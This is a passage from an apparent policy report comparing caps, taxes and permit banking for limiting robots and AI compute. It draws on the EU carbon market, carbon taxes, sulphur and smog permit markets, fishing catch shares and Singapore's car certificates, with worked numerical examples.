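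## What happened when emissions were capped or taxed, and what did saving permits do?

In 2005 the European Union's Emissions Trading System capped carbon dioxide from power stations and heavy industry and let companies trade permits, each covering one ton. Governments set the cap too high and have been correcting it ever since, so the system provides a long record of what happens after officials misjudge a cap. Several countries chose carbon taxes instead, and some have since repealed them.

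### Too many permits, twice

When the EU market opened, nobody had reliable figures for what each factory emitted, so governments handed out about 2.1 billion permits a year based on forecasts, many of them from the companies that would receive the permits free. The first audited figures came out in the spring of 2006. The economists Denny Ellerman and Barbara Buchner calculated that companies had emitted about 80 million tons less in 2005 than their permits allowed, a gap of only 4%. The price of a permit, which had been around €30, halved within weeks and fell to a few cents by the end of 2007.

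Setting the cap 4% too high could push the permit price to zero because the permits for 2005–07 expired at the end of that period. Once companies could see that there would be enough permits, a spare one was worthless. If emissions had instead been 4% above the cap, companies without enough permits would have faced a fine of €40 a ton, and the price would have risen towards the cost of breaking the rule.

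A yearly cap on robots with expiring permits would behave the same way. If a government allowed 80 million robots and firms wanted only 77 million, permits would cost almost nothing by the end of the year, but if firms wanted 83 million, the price would rise until they gave up three million. The EU could have avoided much of its first mistake by measuring emissions for a year or two before capping them, and a government could likewise register robots and chips before limiting them. But two-year-old figures would be a poor guide to demand for machines whose numbers multiply every year.

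From 2008, companies could save unused permits for later periods. The recession then cut production, so companies needed fewer permits. They also covered part of their emissions with credits from projects that cut pollution abroad. By the end of 2012 they had saved 1.75 billion permits, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026). That was almost enough to cover a year of emissions under the cap. About 1.1 billion foreign credits contributed to that surplus. The permit price fell from more than €25 in 2008 to less than €5 in 2013. It didn't fall to zero this time because companies expected to need the saved permits later.

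### Repairing the cap

The EU first postponed the sale of 900 million permits. In 2015 it agreed on an automatic correction called the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. Each year the Commission counts the surplus, which is the number of permits that companies and traders hold beyond what they have needed so far. If the surplus is more than 1,096 million, the EU puts 24% of that number into the reserve over the next twelve months by auctioning fewer permits. If the surplus is between 833 million and 1,096 million, the EU puts the amount above 833 million into the reserve. If the surplus is below 400 million, the EU releases 100 million permits from the reserve for sale.

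The surplus was about 1,023 million permits at the end of 2025, so the reserve will take in 190 million between September 2026 and August 2027. Since 2023, the EU has also cancelled any permits in the reserve above 400 million. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026), it has cancelled more than 3 billion so far. That is nearly three years' supply at the 2025 rate.

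The price recovered once traders expected these rules to make permits scarce. It passed €10 in 2018, briefly passed €100 in 2023, and averaged €74 in 2025, according to *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026), the annual report of the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA. Emissions under the cap fell 1.3% in 2025. Most of the cut came from industry, whose emissions fell 3.3%, according to Silva's *EU industrial emissions decreased by 3.3%* (2026). Emissions are now about half their 2005 level, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises*, and the target for 2030 is a 62% cut.

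Christoph, whose proposal for training permits draws on this history, points out that critics declared the EU's experiment dead before regulators tightened the cap and emissions fell. That is a fair defence, but the repair was slow. The surplus had appeared by 2009, and the reserve didn't start absorbing it until 2019. At its latest growth rate, the world's compute would grow more than ten-thousandfold in ten years. If every correction needed a new law, a compute cap that was too loose would soon stop mattering, so a government would need to build in automatic corrections from the start.

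Politicians can still change an automatic rule. In April 2026, when energy was expensive, the Commission proposed to stop cancelling permits. Governments and the European Parliament agreed in October to keep cancellation but raise the threshold for it from 400 million to 700 million permits. Parliament backed the deal in November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. That month, negotiators also agreed to give energy-hungry industries about 121 million more free permits by 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026). A leaked compromise on a wider reform would make further concessions on free permits and foreign credits, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened*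 (2026). The concession on foreign credits is surprising because they contributed to the last surplus.

### How much did carbon taxes achieve?

Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991 at 250 kronor a ton and has since raised it about sixfold. Drivers and homeowners paid the full rate, while manufacturers paid much less for many years because politicians feared that factories would move abroad. The economist Julius Andersson compared Swedish transport emissions with those of a weighted mix of similar countries. He estimated that the carbon tax and a sales tax on fuel, introduced at about the same time, together cut transport emissions by almost 11% in an average year, mostly because of the carbon tax.

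The Canadian province of British Columbia began taxing carbon in 2008 at C$10 a ton and raised the rate to C$30 by 2012. It used the revenue to cut other taxes. In 2015 Brian Murray and Nicholas Rivers reviewed the research on the tax and concluded that emissions were 5% to 15% lower than they would otherwise have been.

These results are typical of carbon prices. In 2024 Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues pooled 80 studies of 21 carbon taxes and permit markets. At least 17 of the 21 reduced emissions, although most of the prices were low. The statistically significant reductions ranged from 5% to 21% of what emissions would have been without a carbon price, or from 4% to 15% after a correction for journals' tendency to publish striking results. Emissions under the EU cap have fallen by half, a larger drop than any of these estimates, so much of that fall probably has other causes,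 such as subsidies for wind and solar power.

Most of the pooled studies are about permit markets, and the schemes differ in price, coverage and country, so the results can't be used to judge whether a tax or a cap works better. They can be used to estimate roughly how long a modest price might delay growth in robots and compute. If a tax cut the number of robots by 21%, the top of the range, and robots were doubling every year, they would reach any given number about four months later than without the tax. The same cut in compute growing 2.5-fold a year would cause a delay of about three months. To cause a delay of years, a tax would have to slow growth itself, so it would have to keep rising as the machines became cheaper and more useful.

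### Which policies lasted?

Sweden's carbon tax has lasted 35 years, and British Columbia's carbon tax on consumers lasted almost 17. Australia charged a few hundred large emitters A$23 a ton from July 2012. The opposition campaigned against the charge as a tax that raised electricity bills, won the next election and repealed it in July 2014. Legally, emitters were buying permits at a fixed price, and the scheme was due to become a cap with tradable permits a year later, so the repeal ended both the charge and the planned cap.

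Canada's federal charge on fuel started in 2019 at C$20 a ton and reached C$80 in 2024. Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025 and set the charge to zero from 1 April. British Columbia dropped its own consumer tax on the same day. Both governments kept carbon prices for large industrial emitters.

The Canadian case weakens the argument that a dividend will protect a tax. The federal government returned most of the money to households, and a family of four in Ontario received C$1,120 in the last full year. Parliament's budget officer calculated that most households got back more than they paid through the charge. But drivers saw the price at every petrol station, while the rebate arrived as a bank deposit four times a year. Plan A's dividend of $45,000 a person would be much harder to overlook. By comparison, the EU's permit auctions raised €43.2 billion in 2025, less than €100 per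 resident.

Governments have also repealed caps. Ontario opened a carbon market in January 2017, and a new premier cancelled it in July 2018, with almost no compensation for companies that still held permits they had bought. The EU's market has lasted longer than most, perhaps partly because a cap costs companies less in bad times. When the recession came, the price of permits collapsed without any change in the law, which left politicians little reason to repeal the cap. A tax would have stayed the same unless politicians voted to lower it.

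This advantage would become a weakness in a boom. A cap on robots would be hardest to maintain if robots suddenly became more useful, because the price of permits would climb without any official deciding to raise it. The EU faced a similar problem when energy prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine. It responded by selling extra permits to raise €20 billion, mostly by bringing forward sales planned for later years. A tax would stay the same during a boom, which would make it easier to defend but would also allow more robots.

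### Why a saved permit should earn interest

Banking means saving this year's permits for later, and borrowing means using later years' permits now. When firms can bank, the price of a permit should rise at about the interest rate.

Suppose a robot permit costs $50,000 today, the interest rate is 5%, and everyone expects permits to cost $60,000 next year. A trader could borrow $50,000, buy a permit, sell it in a year, repay $52,500 and keep $7,500. As traders did this, their purchases would raise today's price and their sales would lower next year's, until next year's price was only 5% above today's. If people instead expected next year's price to be $40,000, firms holding saved permits would use or sell them today, which would push today's price down. But once no saved permits are left, today's price can stay above next year's unless firms are also allowed to borrow permits from future years.

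The EU market follows this pattern fairly closely. In 2025 a permit for immediate delivery cost €74 on average, and a contract for delivery five years ahead cost €88, according to ESMA. That is a rise of about 3.5% a year.

Today's price therefore depends on what traders think the rules will be many years from now. The price reached €90 in January 2026 and had fallen 29% to €64 by March, although factories needed about as many permits as before. ESMA links the fall to changing expectations about the coming rule review and to energy prices during the conflict in the Middle East. When the Commission published its reform proposal in July, the price rose from about €77 towards €86 within days, according to RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication. Traders were relieved that a new fund of 400 million permits for industry would come out of the existing reserve.

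Interest rates might be extremely high during rapid automation. In the *AI 2040* scenario, output grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s. Investors who could earn similar returns elsewhere would save a robot permit only if they expected its price to rise about as fast. Firms might then save very few permits, even if the law set no limit on saving them.

### A large bank and an empty one

The American programme to reduce acid rain built up one of the largest banks of saved permits. In 1995 the United States capped sulphur dioxide from the dirtiest coal power plants, and the law scheduled a much tighter cap on nearly all power plants from 2000. Companies could see that permits would become scarcer, so they cut emissions early. In the first year, the plants emitted 5.3 million tons, though their permits allowed 8.7 million. By the end of 1999 companies had saved about 11.6 million permits,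 more than the programme issued in 2000. They used some of these in 2000 to emit about a million tons more than that year's permits covered.

Here, saving permits made the air cleaner sooner and eased the move to the tighter cap. Companies saved permits because the rules were about to become stricter and they trusted the government to honour old permits.

The price of saved permits depended heavily on that trust. In 2005 the government announced stricter rules for the eastern states from 2010. Permits issued before 2010 would still cover a full ton each, while later ones would cover only half a ton. The price of a permit, which had stayed below about $200 for years, rose above $1,500 at the end of 2005. In 2008 a court struck down the new rules, and their 2011 replacement required a separate set of permits, so firms could not use the old ones to comply with it. By 2012 an old permit sold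 for less than a dollar at the government's annual auction. A firm that saved a robot permit would face the same risk that a future government would change the rules.

Southern California's RECLAIM market, which started in 1994, gave firms almost no way to save credits for later years. It capped nitrogen oxides and sulphur oxides, which help form smog and fine particles, from several hundred refineries, power plants and factories. Each credit was valid for one year, although firms could shift some between two overlapping yearly cycles. Regulators didn't want firms to save credits for years and then use them all in one smoggy summer. In the early years, firms received many more credits than they needed, and the spare ones expired.

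By 2000 the yearly allocations had fallen close to actual emissions. Then California ran short of electricity, and old gas plants ran far more than usual. Nitrogen oxide credits cost about $4,300 a ton in 1999 and averaged roughly ten times that in 2000. Firms had no saved credits to use, and pollution controls take a year or more to install, so they could only bid against each other for credits or break the rules. Emissions went over the cap. In 2001 the regulator took the large power plants out of the market and let them pay $15,000 for each excess ton, which made the cap close to a tax for the biggest polluters.

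RECLAIM is probably the closest of these cases to a cap on robots, because demand surged and nobody could adjust quickly. A reserve of saved credits would have softened the price rise, but firms would have used it to release more smog in 2000. When harm depends on the year's total, a government has to choose between protecting firms from price spikes and protecting people from spikes in the harm. The government can also make this trade-off by selling extra permits once the price reaches a set level.

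### When someone else holds back

Under a cap, a cutback by one country or company doesn't reduce the total if others buy the permits it frees up. Suppose several countries share a cap on robots, and one of them bans robots in its hospitals. Firms elsewhere buy the hospitals' permits, and the total number of robots stays the same. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on a waterbed in one place makes it rise in another. The same thing happens if an AI company under a compute cap stops training for six months on safety grounds, since its rivals can buy the permits it no longer needs. Under a tax, the company's pause would reduce the total amount of computing power used.

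Banking permits spreads the waterbed effect over time. If firms hold back on building machines one year and nobody wants the spare permits, firms can save the permits and build those machines later.

Cancelling some of the saved permits can stop this. In 2018 the economist Grischa Perino worked out how the new EU rules would affect total emissions when another policy prevented a ton of them. Suppose a country closes a coal plant early, which adds one unused permit to the surplus. If the surplus is large, the reserve takes in 24% of it each year. After five years, the reserve has taken in about 75% of that permit, and the EU later cancels whatever the reserve holds above a threshold. Perino therefore concluded that closing the plant does reduce total emissions, but only while the surplus is large.

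At the end of 2025, the surplus was between 833 million and 1,096 million permits. In that range, the reserve takes everything above 833 million, so every extra unused permit goes into it. But a permit in the reserve can still return to the market unless the EU cancels it. By the end of 2026 the reserve should hold about 647 million permits. The EU would have cancelled about 247 million of them in January 2027 under the old cancellation threshold, but would cancel none under a threshold of 700 million. A country that closed a coal plant in 2026 could then no longer be sure that it had reduced Europe's total emissions.

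For robots and compute, the simplest remedy would be for the government to cancel permits whenever a country or company held back for safety. A company could also make its own pause count by handing in its permits, but it would lose their value.

### Does banking give a cap the benefits of a tax?

*Prices or Quantities Can Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman 2020) compared a cap with full banking and borrowing to a plain cap and a plain tax. In its model, firms know their future costs two full periods before regulators do, which should help banking. Even so, in every case either the plain tax or the plain cap did better than the flexible cap. This suggests that letting firms build more robots in years when robots are valuable and fewer in other years does not necessarily make a cap behave like a tax.

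Extending the original robot example, with 50 million robots expected each year and surprises of $16,000, to two years shows why. Suppose each year's harm depends only on that year's robots, the two surprises are unrelated, firms know both at the start, and there is no interest. With banking and borrowing, the only limit is 100 million robots over the two years.

| Surprise in year one, then year two | Robots under the plain cap | Robots under the tax | Robots with banking and borrowing |
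|---|---|---|---|
| Up, then up | 50 and 50 million | 66 and 66 million | 50 and 50 million |
| Up, then down | 50 and 50 million | 66 and 34 million | 66 and 34 million |
| Down, then up | 50 and 50 million | 34 and 66 million | 34 and 66 million |
| Down, then down | 50 and 50 million | 34 and 34 million | 50 and 50 million |

When the two surprises differ, firms move 16 million permits from one year to the other and end up with the same number of robots each year as under the tax. When the surprises are the same, firms gain nothing by moving permits and have the same number of robots as under the plain cap. Each case happens half the time, so the average loss under the flexible cap, which allows banking and borrowing, is halfway between the losses under the plain cap and the tax. If harm rises by $600 per million robots, the two-year loss is $160 billion under the plain cap, $57.6 billion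 under the tax and $108.8 billion under the flexible cap. If harm rises by $3,000 per million, the losses are $64 billion, $576 billion and $320 billion.

A government that doesn't know how steeply the harm rises might be satisfied with a policy that ranks second. But surprises about robots would probably last for years, so the cases in the first and last rows would be much more common than those in the middle. Banking and borrowing permits would then add little to a plain cap.

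The model in *Bankable Prices* (2018) extends banking and borrowing to taxes as well as caps. In that model, flexibility lets firms smooth their costs but doesn't always improve the outcome, and the ranking depends on the slopes and the kind of uncertainty. Williams, in *Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, offers a simpler rule: allow banking for pollutants that accumulate and forbid it for those that do their damage in the year of release. That rule would forbid firms to save robot permits if the worry is jobs and allow it, as for carbon, if the worry is losing control, though the calculation would have to be redone for a stock that quadruples in a year.

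### Saving and borrowing under a cap that quadruples

Suppose a government issues 1 million permits in the first year, 4 million in the second and 16 million in the third, and each permit lets a firm permanently add one robot.

| What firms do | New robots in year one | New robots in year two | New robots in year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use every permit in its own year | 1 million | 4 million | 16 million |
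| Save all of year one's permits for year two | none | 5 million | 16 million |
| Save all of year one's permits for year three | none | 4 million | 17 million |
| Borrow a quarter of year two's permits | 2 million | 3 million | 16 million |

At fourfold growth a year, saving all of the first year's permits for the second year adds 25% to that year's supply, equal to about two months of growth. Saving them for the third year adds only 6%, or about two weeks of growth. Borrowing a quarter of the second year's permits doubles the first year's supply, equal to six months of growth.

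With emissions, the risk was that the bank of saved permits would grow too large. The EU's bank reached almost a year's emissions because the cap was shrinking slowly and each saved permit stayed important for a long time. Saved permits would matter less under a cap on robots or computing power that grew fourfold each year. Even if firms saved every permit from every earlier year, they could add at most a third to the current year's supply. If the cap only doubled each year, they could add up to 100%, so banking matters more under a slower and stricter plan.

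Borrowing permits becomes more dangerous as growth speeds up, because next year's allowance is so much larger than this year's. If firms could borrow the second year's whole allowance, they would add 5 million robots in the first year instead of 1 million. Firms would often want to borrow, because a robot cap that quadruples makes permits more plentiful, and they will expect lower prices unless demand for robots grows as fast. An emissions cap usually tightens, so companies expect higher prices and save permits.

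This matters a great deal if the cap is meant to give researchers time to make AI systems safe. The government would presumably set each year's number by how many robots people could control by then. Saving a permit delays a robot until researchers know more, whereas borrowing brings one forward. If each permit covers one robot for life, saving never raises the total number of robots above the plan, but borrowing does so immediately. In the table, the firms that borrow have 2 million robots at the end of the first year instead of 1 million. If people can't switch off more than 1.5 million, it doesn't help that the total is back on schedule a year later.

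This result depends on the type of permit. If a permit instead gives the right to use a robot for one year, and the ceiling is 4 million working robots in the second year, saved permits would allow 5 million, so saving could also break the ceiling. A government worried about the total number of machines should therefore either issue permits for the life of the robot or let unused yearly permits expire.

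Another risk is that firms would use saved permits when robots became much more valuable, which may also be when each robot is most dangerous. In a deal between the United States and China, each side would worry that the other was saving permits for a sudden build-up. But if the number of permits issued quadrupled each year, saved permits could add at most a third to any year's supply, and inspectors could check how many each side had saved in a shared register. Many governments would probably accept that risk in exchange for some protection against a price spike like southern California's.

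Borrowed permits may also never be repaid. A firm that has used next year's permits has a strong reason to lobby for a looser cap next year, and the robots it bought are already at work. Governments can borrow too, as the EU did when it sold permits earlier than planned. It is now supposed to repay them by selling fewer, while industry is asking for more. A government that paid everyone $45,000 a year from permit sales would be very tempted to sell some of next year's permits early, so a law that forbids firms to borrow should apply to the government too.

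## What do fishing quotas and Singapore's car quota show?

The emissions caps came with permits, so each company knew how much it could emit. For most of the twentieth century, fisheries had caps without permits, and nobody owned any part of the total. Managers set a catch limit, which is the total weight of one kind of fish that all boats together may land in a year, and typically closed the season when the fleet reached it. Since the 1980s, many governments have divided the total into catch shares, which are fixed and usually tradable fractions of it. If the limit is 50 million pounds, a 0.1% share lets its owner land 50,000 pounds. If managers cut the limit by a fifth, the same share allows 40,000.

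### A two-day halibut season

The season for Pacific halibut off Alaska shrank from about 125 days in 1975 to about 25 by 1980 and two or three by the late 1980s, according to Kotlarov (2018) in *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries*. Commercial landings rose from 22 million pounds in 1977 to 74 million in 1988, so the fish weren't running out.

The season shrank because the fleet grew larger and more powerful. Any halibut that one crew left in the water could be caught by another, so owners bought more gear and stronger boats. Managers then had to close the season sooner to keep the catch near the limit, which made speed even more valuable. If every boat catches fish twice as fast, the fleet lands the same total in half the time, and the owners have spent money on extra equipment without gaining anything. Newcomers could join with an open skiff and some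 longline gear, and by the mid-1980s about 3,500 vessels fished for halibut.

Crews had to go out on the set day in any weather. The Los Angeles Times (1992) described boats returning from a one-day season so loaded with fish that only inches of hull showed above the water. A fisherman told PBS's *Management, Overfishing, & Alaskan Halibut* that crews set as much gear as they could and often failed to recover it, so the lost hooks kept killing fish. The fleet still sometimes exceeded the catch limit, because managers could hardly track the catch during such a short season.

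In 1979 Canada tried to limit the number of halibut boats by issuing 435 licences, but the owners still raced each other for fish. The season shrank from 60 days to six in about ten years, according to a halibut commissioner's testimony on openparliament.ca. Wild Pacific Halibut's *Deeper Dive*, an industry account, says the licences increased the number of boats, because fewer than 100 had been fishing before.

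A cap on robots could fail in the same way if each permit covered one robot regardless of what it could do. Firms would buy stronger and faster robots and run them day and night, and officials would have to keep cutting the number of permits to hold the amount of work robots do steady. Counting compute in H100-equivalents avoids some of this, because a faster chip uses up more of the cap. Better algorithms would still let each chip do more.

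### What catch shares changed

Alaska's halibut fishery switched to catch shares in 1995. The season that year ran from 15 March to 15 November, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program* (2024), and it has lasted about eight months ever since. An owner who can catch his 50,000 pounds at any time in the season has no reason to race, so he can wait for calm weather or a good price. Knapp's *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* reports that the share of Alaska's halibut reaching buyers fresh more than doubled, and that rescues and deaths fell sharply. A later government safety assessment concluded more cautiously that hazards had probably decreased somewhat but that deaths continued.

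The fleet turned out to be far larger than necessary. Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski found in *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota* that the number of halibut vessels had fallen 73% by 2014. *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish* reports a fall of 47% by 2010, from 2,057 to 1,090. Several thousand crew jobs probably disappeared from the halibut and sablefish fisheries. Crew who kept their jobs told Szymkowiak and colleagues that their earnings became steadier and generally higher, though their share of each boat's revenue fell.

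The catch limit had protected the halibut fairly well before 1995. In the early 1990s, boats were catching much more per unit of gear than in earlier decades, a sign of plentiful fish. The main effect of the shares was to end the waste of boats, gear and lives. If a government set a yearly limit on robots and let firms build them first-come, first-served, firms might stay within the limit, but they would race to build before it was reached. Tradable permits or a tax would remove that race.

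### How much of this holds for other fisheries?

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) compared more than 11,000 fisheries between 1950 and 2003, counting a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below 10% of its highest recorded level. By 2003, fisheries with catch shares were half as likely to have collapsed as the others. Pacific Standard's *Teach a Man to Share a Fish, and He'll Fish Forever* reports that fisheries that had used shares longer were in better shape. Costello and colleagues estimated that if every fishery had adopted shares in 1970, about 9% would have collapsed by 2003 instead of 27%.

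That estimate extends the results of a small group of fisheries to the whole world. Only 121 of the fisheries had catch shares, mostly in rich countries such as New Zealand, Iceland and Australia, where governments also had good fisheries science and could enforce a limit. Costello and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing fisheries for similar species in the same parts of the ocean, but they couldn't measure the quality of the officials. Catches are also an imperfect measure of how many fish are left. In 2009 Cindy Chu found that 12 of the 20 stocks she studied grew after the switch to catch shares, while eight kept shrinking.

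The evidence on racing is stronger. *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) used monthly landings to compare 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with similar fisheries that didn't. Shares lengthened seasons on average, but in fisheries with several species, crews sometimes caught the lower-priced fish faster to leave time for the valuable ones. The comparison left out state fisheries and those without monthly records, such as Alaskan crab. Managers also don't choose fisheries for shares at random. Alaska's regional council approved the halibut plan after years of worsening races, so the effect might be smaller in fisheries where racing is less severe.

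### A fee when nobody knows how many fish there are

Governments can also tax each ton of fish that boats land, but almost none do. Jensen and Vestergaard, in *Prices versus Quantities in Fisheries Models* (2003), cite a count of about 55 fisheries under individual quotas and none under taxes. Yet Weitzman concluded in *Landing Fees vs Harvest Quotas with Uncertain Fish Stocks* (2002) that a tax is better than a quota when regulators don't know how many fish there will be.

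Suppose a ton of fish sells for $3,000. Fish are harder to find when there are fewer of them, and catching a ton costs $2,000 when 100,000 tons remain in the water. Leaving that ton in the water is worth $1,000 to future seasons, because the survivors breed. The best time to stop fishing is therefore when 100,000 tons remain, because the profit from catching the next ton is also $1,000.

The regulator has to choose a quota or a fee before anyone knows whether the season will start with 130,000, 150,000 or 170,000 tons of fish. It expects 150,000 on average, so it sets a quota of 50,000 tons or a fee of $1,000 a ton.

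| Fish at the start of the season | Catch under the quota | Fish left under the quota | Catch under the fee | Fish left under the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 tons | 50,000 tons | 80,000 tons | 30,000 tons | 100,000 tons |
| 150,000 tons | 50,000 tons | 100,000 tons | 50,000 tons | 100,000 tons |
| 170,000 tons | 50,000 tons | 120,000 tons | 70,000 tons | 100,000 tons |

Under the fee, crews stop fishing when the next ton would cost more than $2,000 to catch. That happens when 100,000 tons of fish are left, however many there were at the start. Crews don't need to count the fish, because they notice when fish become hard to find. The quota fixes the catch instead, so if the estimate of the starting stock is wrong by some number of tons, the amount left in the water is off by the same number.

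The result holds only if the cost of catching a ton depends on the remaining stock alone. Jensen and Vestergaard considered herring, which swim in dense schools. Boats can catch them cheaply until few are left, so crews get no warning that the stock is running low. They argued that Weitzman's original 1974 formula applies to such fish, under which a tax is better if the cost of catching more fish rises faster than the benefit falls.

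Hansen (2008), in a comment on *Prices versus Quantities in Fisheries Models*, replied that a quota always works better than a fee for this kind of fishery. Suppose a herring stock can supply at most 100,000 tons a year without shrinking. With a quota of 100,000 tons, crews can catch that amount every year. If a fee leads them to catch 90,000 tons, the fishery loses 10,000 tons. If it leads them to try for 110,000, they run the stock down until it can't supply that much. Hansen, Jensen and Russell (2006), in *Prices versus Quantities*, trace the mistake to an assumption that catches under a fee will average out to the quota, which can't happen when the quota already equals the most the stock can supply in the long run.

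Many fisheries lie between these cases, because costs depend on both how many fish remain and how many the boats catch. Hansen and Jensen (2013) show that Weitzman's result doesn't carry over to such fisheries. In the simulations in *Landing Fees versus Fish Quotas* (Hannesson and Kennedy 2005), a fee did better when regulators estimated the stock badly, but a quota could do better when the price of fish, or how easy they were to catch, varied unpredictably. Jaeger (2001), in a comment on *Landing Fees versus Harvest Quotas with Uncertain Fish Stocks*, accepts Weitzman's mathematics but thinks the result has little to do with the classic choice between prices and quantities, because the model has no firms with different costs whose choices a price could coordinate.

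### Which doubts about robots are like doubts about fish?

The closest match to the fishing case is doubt about how many robots already exist. In the original robot example, the best number of robots is 50 million, at which point the next one is worth $50,000. Suppose the government thinks firms own 20 million, but the true figure could be 10 million or 30 million. If it allows 30 million new robots, firms end up with 40, 50 or 60 million. If it instead charges $50,000 for each new robot, they end up with 50 million every time. Like the fishing crews, firms respond to the total without having to count it, because each firm stops buying when another robot is no longer worth the tax.

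This advantage of a tax is probably small, because a government could remove the uncertainty by registering existing robots and capping the total number instead of the number added.

A fee works in Weitzman's fishing model because a good year adds fish without changing the profit on the last ton worth catching. Uncertainty about the value of robots is a different problem, because a software breakthrough changes what every robot is worth. Weitzman's 1974 formula applies to that case.

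The fishing example also doesn't help with uncertainty about the point at which people could no longer switch the robots off. A crew can tell when fish are running out, but a hotel that buys a cleaning robot learns nothing about how close that point is. If researchers knew roughly where it was, it would resemble the herring stock's upper limit, which favours a cap.

Hansen and colleagues also studied uncertainty about how much people cheat, which is a problem for limits on robots as well as fishing. In most of the fisheries they surveyed, illegal landings were about a fifth of the total, though the estimates were very imprecise. Under a quota, crews land their legal fish first and then keep fishing illegally until the expected penalty outweighs the profit from catching more, so the illegal catch comes on top of the quota. Under a fee, they hide some fish to avoid paying, but they still stop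 fishing when the next ton isn't worth the fee, so the total catch doesn't depend on how much they hide.

Suppose the expected penalty for hiding another robot rises by $10,000 for each million that firms have already hidden. Under the $50,000 tax, firms hide 5 million robots and register 45 million, so they own 50 million in total. Under a cap of 50 million, they own the permitted 50 million and hide another 4.5 million. If inspectors are only half as effective, firms hide 10 million under the tax but still own 50 million, whereas under the cap the total rises to 58 million. Hansen and colleagues assume that penalties are the same under both rules and that the only cost of hiding a robot is the expected penalty. They also assume that the government wants to catch the cheats, which may not be true of a government that has promised a rival to hold back.

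### Who gets the shares?

American law didn't allow officials to auction fishing quota when Alaska planned its halibut shares, so boat owners received them free, in proportion to past catches. Fishers had expected this, and Kotlarov describes newcomers joining the fishery and older fishers putting off retirement to build up a record of catches. Some fished at a loss for years to do so.

Free robot permits would cause the same rush. If the government announced that everyone who owned a robot on a date next year would get a permit worth $50,000, a firm could profit by buying a robot that otherwise lost it $40,000. Officials could avoid this by basing the permits on ownership at a past date or by auctioning them.

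The first owners of the halibut shares kept most of the gain, and later fishers had to buy shares to enter. Some owners stopped fishing. The law let original recipients hire skippers to catch their fish, and those skippers landed 13% of the halibut in 1995 and 46% in 2010. The owners typically kept 50–60% of the revenue, and the skipper paid for crew and fuel from the rest. Szymkowiak and colleagues consider many of these arrangements leases in practice.

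Iceland had a longer fight over the same question. It gave boats shares of the cod catch in 1984 based on their recent catches, and a 1990 law made the shares fully tradable. Some owners got rich by selling their shares, and fishing left some villages. No company may hold more than 12% of the national quota by value, but the ten largest together hold more than half. In 2007 the United Nations Human Rights Committee sided with two fishermen whom Iceland had punished for fishing without quota, and found the system discriminatory. Iceland has charged quota owners a fee since 2004, and in July 2025 its parliament passed a large increase after a record-breaking debate.

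New Zealand's dispute in the 1980s was about who had originally owned the fish. The Treaty of Waitangi of 1840 had guaranteed Māori their fisheries, and Māori groups went to court when the government began handing out quota in 1986. In a 1992 settlement, the government paid for Māori to acquire half of the country's largest fishing company and promised them 20% of the quota for any species added later. New Zealand also made the mistake of giving fishers rights to fixed tonnages, so it had to buy quota back whenever it wanted a smaller catch. When scientists found far fewer orange roughy than they had expected, buying back quota looked so expensive that in 1990 the government turned the tonnages into shares of a total it could change. A government that sold permits for a fixed number of robots would likewise have to buy permits back if the machines proved more dangerous than it had thought.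 Yearly permits, or shares of a cap that officials reset, would avoid that expense.

Concentrated ownership matters more under a cap than under a tax. A large AI company could buy compute permits partly to keep them from its competitors. It can't do this under a tax, because anyone who pays can have another chip. Alaska limits how much fishing quota one owner can hold and how much one boat can land, and it lets only original recipients and experienced crew members buy shares. These rules kept the fleet varied, with some loss of efficiency.

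Quotas also give fishers a reason to throw fish away. A crew whose quota is measured in pounds may dump small or cheap fish, usually dead, to save quota for more valuable ones. Studies reviewed by Jensen and Vestergaard (2002) found that tradable quotas can cause this even when society would be better off if the crew brought the fish ashore. Similarly, under a cap on robots, owners may scrap working robots to use their permits for better ones. That would waste robots and make the remaining ones more capable on average, so the cap would limit harm less than you would expect from the number of permits.

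### Singapore's car certificates

Singapore's car quota is probably the closest precedent for capping the growth of a stock of machines. The government had taxed cars heavily since the 1970s, but incomes rose quickly and people kept buying them. In 1990 it capped the number of vehicles. Anyone who wants a new car must first win a certificate of entitlement, which lasts ten years. The government auctions certificates twice a month, and every winner pays the highest losing bid plus one dollar, almost the same rule as in the three-firm example.

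Singapore sells enough certificates to replace the cars that have left the roads, plus any growth the government permits. The government allowed growth of 3% a year until 2009, then cut the rate in steps to 0.25% in 2015. Since 2018 it has allowed no growth in cars and motorcycles. In the early years officials forecast how many cars owners would scrap, and they issued too many certificates when owners kept their cars longer than expected. Since 2010 they have counted the cars actually taken off the roads.

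Certificate prices have been unstable. In November 2008, during the financial crisis, a certificate for a small car sold for S$2. In October 2023, a certificate for a large car cost S$150,001, more than many of the cars themselves. The cap limited the number of cars in both years, but buyers bore all the uncertainty about the price.

Part of the swing comes from the certificates' ten-year term. Singapore issued many in the mid-2000s and few around 2010, so many expired in the mid-2010s and few around 2020, and the supply of new certificates rose and fell with them. Fast growth would make this much worse for robots. Suppose a cap lets the stock double every year until it reaches 80 million and then holds it there. Half of the robots would have certificates from the final year of growth. If certificates lasted ten years, fewer than 100,000 would expire in the first year after the freeze, but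 40 million would expire in the tenth. A treasury that relied on the auctions would earn almost nothing for years and then a very large sum. Permits renewed every year would spread the revenue evenly.

Singapore could tolerate mistakes in its car quota because 3% annual growth takes 23 years to double the number of cars. With a tenth of its certificates expiring each year and 3% growth, issuing 10% too many new ones would add about 1.3% to the number of cars. If the number of robots were doubling every year, the same mistake would add 10%.

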